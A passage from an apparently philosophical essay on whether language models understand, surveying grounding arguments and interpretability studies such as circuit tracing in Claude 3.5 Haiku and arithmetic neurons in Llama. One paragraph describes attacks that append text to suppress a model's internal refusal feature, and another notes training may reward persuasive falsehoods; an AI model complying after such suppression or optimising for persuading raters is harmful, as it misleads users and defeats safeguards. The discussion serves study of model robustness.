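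A language model gets its information about the world second-hand, but so do most people on subjects such as enriched uranium. A harder requirement for meaning is a standard of truth. Predicting the next token doesn't supply one, since a false sentence can be as predictable as a true one. But companies usually ask the people who rate a model's answers to prefer truthful ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on these ratings gives the model the function of producing true statements, so a false answer is a failure by the standard of its own training. They do not conclude that the model understands anything. Representing something doesn't require understanding it, as when a neuron represents an edge.

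Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that the ratings matter so much. He thinks training on them mainly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representation of language largely unchanged, and he notes that earlier GPT models had similar abilities without this training. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the function of an internal state depends on its history as well as its present structure.

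A more awkward problem is that raters can reward only what seems true to them, so they reward a convincing falsehood as much as the truth. Training may therefore have given the model the function of producing whatever persuades raters. Persuasiveness is a proxy for truth, much as long words were a proxy for good writing. Cappelen and Dever's stop-sign program raised a similar doubt.

### Cameras, tools and bodies

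Harnad's solution and the robot reply to Searle both suggest that a system needs senses or a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree. They consider CLIP, a program that learns to match photographs with captions. CLIP connects the word "dog" with pictures of dogs, but this only relates one kind of input to another. Its training rewards it for pairing items from a collection, and they see nothing in this that would make a false statement about the world count as a failure.

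Connecting a language model to a robot doesn't automatically help either. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and a robot carries them out. If the robot drops the apple, the language model doesn't change, because nobody trains it on the results. Hill and colleagues instead trained a program to move around a virtual room, where it looked at unfamiliar objects and was given their names, such as "This is a dax". It then had to pick up a dax, and got a reward only if it chose the right object. Its use of the word therefore depended on the results of its actions, at least in that virtual world.

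The same distinction applies to tools. A search engine gives a language model more text, which may be as unreliable as the text it trained on. A thermometer reading also reaches the model as text, but it depends on the temperature, not on what somebody wrote about it.

### False text and fooled sensors

Of these accounts, only Bender and Koller's predicts a particular weakness. The others explain how a model's words could have meaning, but a system can meet their conditions and still be badly wrong. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano came from a single false sentence, but he still refers to Peano. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, an animal's alarm state represents predators even if it usually goes off when there are none.

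Merrill's learner succeeds because every answer it receives is true. If someone could insert a false answer saying that "2+2" equals "3", the learner would give "2+2" the same label as "1+2". Someone who writes web pages for language models to find can try to mislead them in much the same way.

A system that has only text can still compare one text with another. In 1440, the scholar Lorenzo Valla exposed a forged document in which the emperor Constantine gave the pope power over the western empire. His evidence included Latin words that nobody used in Constantine's time. The conceptual-role account suggests that such comparisons work because a false statement is easier to catch when it conflicts with many others. But comparison does little to expose a lie that is consistent with everything else, or one about an event that only the liar has described.

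A system can use sensors to check what people write, but attackers can deceive sensors too, as the stickers on stop signs showed. An extra sensor helps most when the attacker doesn't control what it records. If an insurer asks for a photograph of a damaged car as well as a written description, a dishonest claimant can fake both. Sending an inspector costs more, but the claimant then has to damage a real car or bribe the inspector.

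Being able to act helps for the same reason. The driver in Goldman's example can't tell a barn from a painted front because he sees it only from the road. If he stopped and walked round the back, he would find out, unless someone had built the other three walls too.

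## What do the insides of present language models show?

Goldman's driver has to judge each barn by its front. Most users of a language model are in a similar position because they see only its answers, but anyone with a copy of the model can also read and change every number inside it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a young field, use this access to find out which internal states lead to which answers. Their findings matter for gaming because two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and then respond very differently to someone trying to fool them.

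### Finding a concept among the numbers

While a language model processes a text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each of its layers reads these lists and adds to them. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a pattern in the list that marks something about the text, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. On the most widely used hypothesis, each feature is a direction in the space of possible lists, so a weighted sum can detect it:

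score = w · h + b

Here h is the list, w is a list of weights of the same length, w · h is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. A positive score means the feature is present. A researcher can find suitable weights by training on labelled examples, and the result is called a probe.

A probe can find only the features that researchers thought to look for. Looking at single neurons doesn't help much either, because a model represents more features than it has neurons, and each neuron takes part in many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the model's activations from a much larger set of units, nearly all of which must stay at zero for any given text. Many of these units each respond to a single recognisable thing.

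*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic found a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The unit responded to photographs of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. When the researchers fixed the unit's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the bridge.

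This second step is essential because a convincing label is weak evidence that the model uses the feature. Beckmann and Queloz cite work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders produced interpretable features even from networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing. Changing a feature and watching the output is a much better test.

### Tracing a diagnosis

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied both steps to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that uses 30 million interpretable features in place of neurons. For a given prompt, they could graph which features activated which others in producing the answer. The replacement only approximates Haiku, so each graph is a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by changing the same features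 in Haiku itself.

The researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph showed a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", so the state was an intermediate step. But the graph also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

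A medical prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude had to choose one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely choices were disturbed vision and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. A model could produce these words only because they often appear near words like "pregnant" and "blood pressure".

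The graph showed that the symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, although the word did not appear in the prompt, and that those features activated features for its other symptoms. Features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's most likely question changed to whether the woman had lost her appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

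This is good evidence that, for this patient, the answer depended on a representation of the disease. But it was one textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on such tools in place of a doctor. In another case, a man had swollen ankles and was short of breath, and Claude asked about chest pain. This was a good question, but the graph did not show whether Claude had chosen it by comparing the possible diagnoses. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) gives rough maps of where five models store knowledge about symptoms, diseases and drugs, but a doctor cannot tell from such a map whether a particular answer used a stored fact.

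If a model's answer depends on the disease, rewording the prompt without changing the symptoms shouldn't change the answer, though one prompt can't confirm this. Relying on the disease doesn't protect the model against a patient who lies. Someone who wants a certain drug could report the right symptoms, and the model's features for the disease would presumably respond as they would to an honest patient.

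### A board the network never saw

The best-known early evidence of this kind came from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Beckmann and Queloz recount that in 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move from written lists of moves. The network was not given the board or the rules. Its moves were nearly always legal, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of its training. Games with that opening make up a quarter of all possible games.

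Knowing the colour of every disc helps in choosing legal moves, and a single move can change the colour of many discs. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal numbers. Simple probes based on weighted sums did badly, but more complicated ones had error rates as low as 1.7 percent. This left some doubt about whether the network or the probe was working out the position.

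Nanda and colleagues removed much of that doubt by looking for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Suppose the network records one number for whose disc it is (+1 for the player about to move, −1 for the opponent) and another for whose turn it is (+1 for black, −1 for white). A disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. No weighted sum of them has the right sign in all four cases, so a simple probe for black discs fails even though the network contains the information. Probes for "mine" and "yours" were almost perfectly accurate.

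Both teams then changed the internal record of a disc, and the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it was using the record. But it seemed to rely on the record less near the end of a game. Nanda and colleagues suspected that simpler rules were enough once few squares were left. Later work found many such rules in the network alongside the record of the board, including neurons that track how far the game has gone and make moves that are common at that stage more likely.

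### Two ways to add

Arithmetic shows more clearly how partial rules can combine. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one route that estimates the sum at about 92 and another that works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. Neither route can solve the problem alone, but together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The combination works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85. So a rough rule can be part of a reliable method, and finding one inside a model doesn't show that the model is guessing. When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the method taught in schools, in which you add the last digits and carry the 1. That method is correct, but Claude didn't use it, so a model's explanation of its own method is weak evidence.

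Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts that didn't look like sums. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 1959 to the journal's volume number gives the year of publication, so the correct prediction was 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model was therefore using addition to date a journal article, a task for which a table of memorised sums would have been little use.

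Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more widely shared mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treated August as 8, added 6 to get 14, and then converted 14 to February. It did not move six places round a circle of months, although the researchers already knew that it represents the months in a circle. The same 28 neurons in one layer did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

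These neurons record the sum as positions on several circles, like the hands of clocks that run at different speeds. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360 × n/T degrees, so numbers that differ by T share a position. The table shows what information each circle gives the model about the number 14.

| Period | Other sums below 40 in the same position as 14 | Angle between 14 and 15 |
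|---|---|---|
| 2 | every other even number | 180° |
| 5 | 4, 9, 19, 24, 29, 34, 39 | 72° |
| 10 | 4, 24, 34 | 36° |
| 20 | 34 | 18° |
| 50 | none | 7.2° |

Circles with short periods separate neighbouring numbers well but confuse distant ones, and circles with long periods do the opposite. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons with a period of 2, the model's answers drifted towards neighbouring numbers, as expected.

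Switching off all 28 neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent. When the researchers instead kept those 28 and switched off all the other neurons of that type in the layer, accuracy was 86 percent. They also copied the relevant internal state from the question about August into the model's processing of an unrelated sum, and the model answered 14.

When the model gave the wrong month, it had often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. It got "twenty months after October" wrong, for example, where the correct total is 30. Feucht and colleagues copied the internal states from month questions the model had got wrong into ordinary sums, and the correct total appeared in 63 percent of cases. Someone checking only the final answers would have counted these cases as failures of addition.

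*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in the closely related model Llama 3 8B as a "bag of heuristics". For instance, one neuron responds to numbers greater than 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. This is compatible with the account of the 28 shared neurons, since each of those also supplies only part of an answer. Reliability depends on whether the parts together determine the right answer, and for which numbers. Queloz and Beckmann note that some of the heuristics in Llama 3 work only for a limited range of numbers, so an attacker who knew those ranges would know where to look for errors.

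### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz sort findings like these into three levels. A model has conceptual understanding when it connects many descriptions of a thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, to a single feature. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects features in ways that match the facts. These facts may be fixed, such as which sport Michael Jordan played, or change from moment to moment, such as the state of an Othello board. It has principled understanding, the highest level, when it replaces separate facts with a procedure that produces them all.

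Their main example of the third level is a tiny network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers and start again from 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100 percent. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles and add the angles. It switched to this method only when the training penalised large parameters, which favours a compact procedure over a long list of memorised sums.

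The levels fit functional understanding well, because each higher level lets a system handle more unfamiliar cases. But they don't describe whole models, because a single model can apply a general procedure to one question and repeat a memorised sentence in answer to the next. A high level doesn't guarantee good answers either. Llama's addition mechanism is general, and the model still names the wrong month.

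### Competing routes to an answer

By 2026, Queloz and Beckmann had made this mixture central to their account. They argue that a language model contains many mechanisms of uneven reliability that work in parallel with nothing in charge. They compare it to a jury whose members are replaced every morning and leave notes for the next group. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury has to return one verdict.

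One of their examples is a circuit, meaning a group of components that together carry out a procedure. This one checks whether an argument is valid from its form alone. Both of these arguments are valid:

- All apples are edible fruits, and all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits.
- All apples are vegetations, and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions.

The circuit classifies both correctly, but the model is less likely to accept the second because other mechanisms respond to how believable the sentences are and outweigh the circuit.

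On this view, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if it has a sound mechanism, the case activates that mechanism, the model applies it correctly, and the mechanism controls the output. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general its mechanisms are, from its hold, which is how reliably those mechanisms determine what the model does. They and a colleague recovered an accurate map of Manhattan from the taxi network that broke down on detours, so they think its understanding had depth but a weak hold.

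The distinction explains how people can game a model that has the right mechanism. In the simplest picture, the mechanisms' contributions add up:

score = s + h

Here, s comes from the sound mechanism and h from a shortcut. Suppose a program scores film reviews, and a positive total means "favourable". The text of an enthusiastic review contributes +2, but the name of an actor who usually appears in bad films contributes −3. The total is −1, so the program calls the review unfavourable. An attacker only has to find an input that makes the shortcut's contribution larger, without interfering with the sound mechanism. Real models are more complicated because later layers also process the earlier contributions, but their layers do add to a shared list of numbers.

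Eshuijs and colleagues trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on reviews in which certain actors' names went with good or bad opinions, and found that it used a shortcut of this kind. The model classified reviews accurately, but some of its components used the actor's name to shift the result towards positive or negative before the model had finished processing the review. Swapping the name for one with the opposite association often reversed the result. A film company that knew this could improve its scores by choosing which names its reviewers mentioned.

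Attackers have also stopped a sound mechanism from working. Chat models normally refuse certain dangerous requests, and researchers have found an internal feature that triggers these refusals. According to research that Queloz and Beckmann cite, some attacks suppress this feature by adding a string of text to the request. The model then complies, although it still has the mechanism for refusing. This is some of the most direct evidence linking a successful attack to what happens inside a model. It also shows that testing whether a model can recognise a dangerous request is not enough, because an attacker may be able to stop that ability from affecting the answer.

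Understanding why a model fails can suggest how to fix it. In one study, models had to balance brackets, and unreliable mechanisms inside them outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 percent without teaching the models anything new. If the reliable mechanisms had been missing, the models would have needed more training.

Removing a bad mechanism may be harder, because models often have several ways to do the same thing. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task on its own, each time discouraging the search from reusing connections it had already found. They found several sets with little overlap. When they blocked any one of the connections that had seemed essential, the model could still do the task. A company that removes one shortcut from an insurance program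 may therefore leave another that uses the same cue. It also can't assume that an answer is unreliable just because the one good mechanism it knows about was inactive.

These cases show how an attack can get past a sound mechanism, but not how often such mechanisms withstand attack. To find out, researchers could train several models to the same accuracy, measure how much each relies on shortcuts, and then have people who haven't seen those measurements try to fool them. If the models that relied less on shortcuts were much harder to fool, that would support the critics' claim that a lack of functional understanding makes systems easy to game.

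### Is it still only statistics about words?

Many writers think that findings like these do not justify saying that language models understand. Queloz and Beckmann count Bender, Titus and Murray Shanahan among those who prefer to describe the models in mathematical or statistical terms. On this view, a model computes which words are likely to follow which others, and calling some of its numbers "the preeclampsia feature" only adds a human interpretation.

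One argument for this view is that such features should appear whether or not the model understands anything. Any system that predicts text well has to compress the patterns in it, and many of those patterns exist because of things in the world, so some of the system's internal numbers will correlate with those things. Beckmann and Queloz discuss an analogy with climate models. Jet streams appear in a climate simulation even if no variable in the program stands for them, and a researcher could detect them in its numbers, but nobody would say the program understands jet streams.

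They reply that the Othello network stores the board in a form that simple probes can read, that the layout of its internal directions resembles the board, and that changing the stored board changes the network's moves. The second point is the weakest, because Li and colleagues found traces of the same layout even with probes trained on random data derived from the moves. The third is much stronger, but it doesn't quite refute the analogy, because shifting the winds in a climate simulation so that the jet stream moved would also change the simulated weather.

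The analogy suggests that both sides are partly right. A climate program can predict what would happen if a jet stream moved, which is a kind of functional understanding, but nobody thinks jet streams mean anything to it. Similarly, the experiments on features can show what a model's answers depend on, but not whether its states mean anything to the model, so they neither strengthen nor weaken Searle's argument.

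These findings also don't settle how words connect to the world. The Othello network learned from text alone, which counts against the idea that text can teach a system only about text. But the rules of Othello refer only to positions on a board, and a list of moves determines every position exactly. Nobody can work out what a coconut is like that completely from word order. The network's internal board would also fit any other game with the same structure, such as one played with red and green tiles, just as the definitions of "blick" and "wug" fitted both cats and dogs.

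Calling a model "only statistics" is a more useful criticism when it leads to a prediction. If it means that models rely on surface cues, it was correct for the film reviews but not for the months, since one small group of neurons added months, hours and plain numbers regardless of the wording. If it means only that the model learned everything it does from the statistics of text, it is true in both cases, so an insurer could not use it to tell which would be easier to fool.

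### How far the findings reach

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Even in those cases, the graphs show only a small part of the model's computation. They do not explain why each step draws on particular earlier tokens, because they copy that pattern from the original model. They also include "error" terms for whatever the replacement model does not reproduce.

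Tests that change a feature have a weakness too. In some of the experiments on Claude, the researchers had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get an interesting effect. Feucht and colleagues also needed a strong push to change Llama's sums by altering the circles alone. Such a push can show that a feature is able to influence an answer, but the feature may contribute much less in ordinary use, and undiscovered mechanisms may contribute the rest.

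Most of the detailed results also come from small or old models. Feucht and colleagues do not assume that other models add the way Llama-3.1-8B does. Queloz and Beckmann reply that small models show what this type of network can learn, and they cite research suggesting that larger ones are, if anything, better at finding general procedures. They accept that a model can have a good procedure without relying on it. A larger model also has room for more shortcuts.

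Evidence from a few well-chosen prompts may still be useful to ordinary users. A doctor whose patients resemble the published cases has some reason to think that the model will handle them in the same way. The evidence is much less useful against an attacker, who can try thousands of unusual prompts and needs only one on which a shortcut determines the model's answer.
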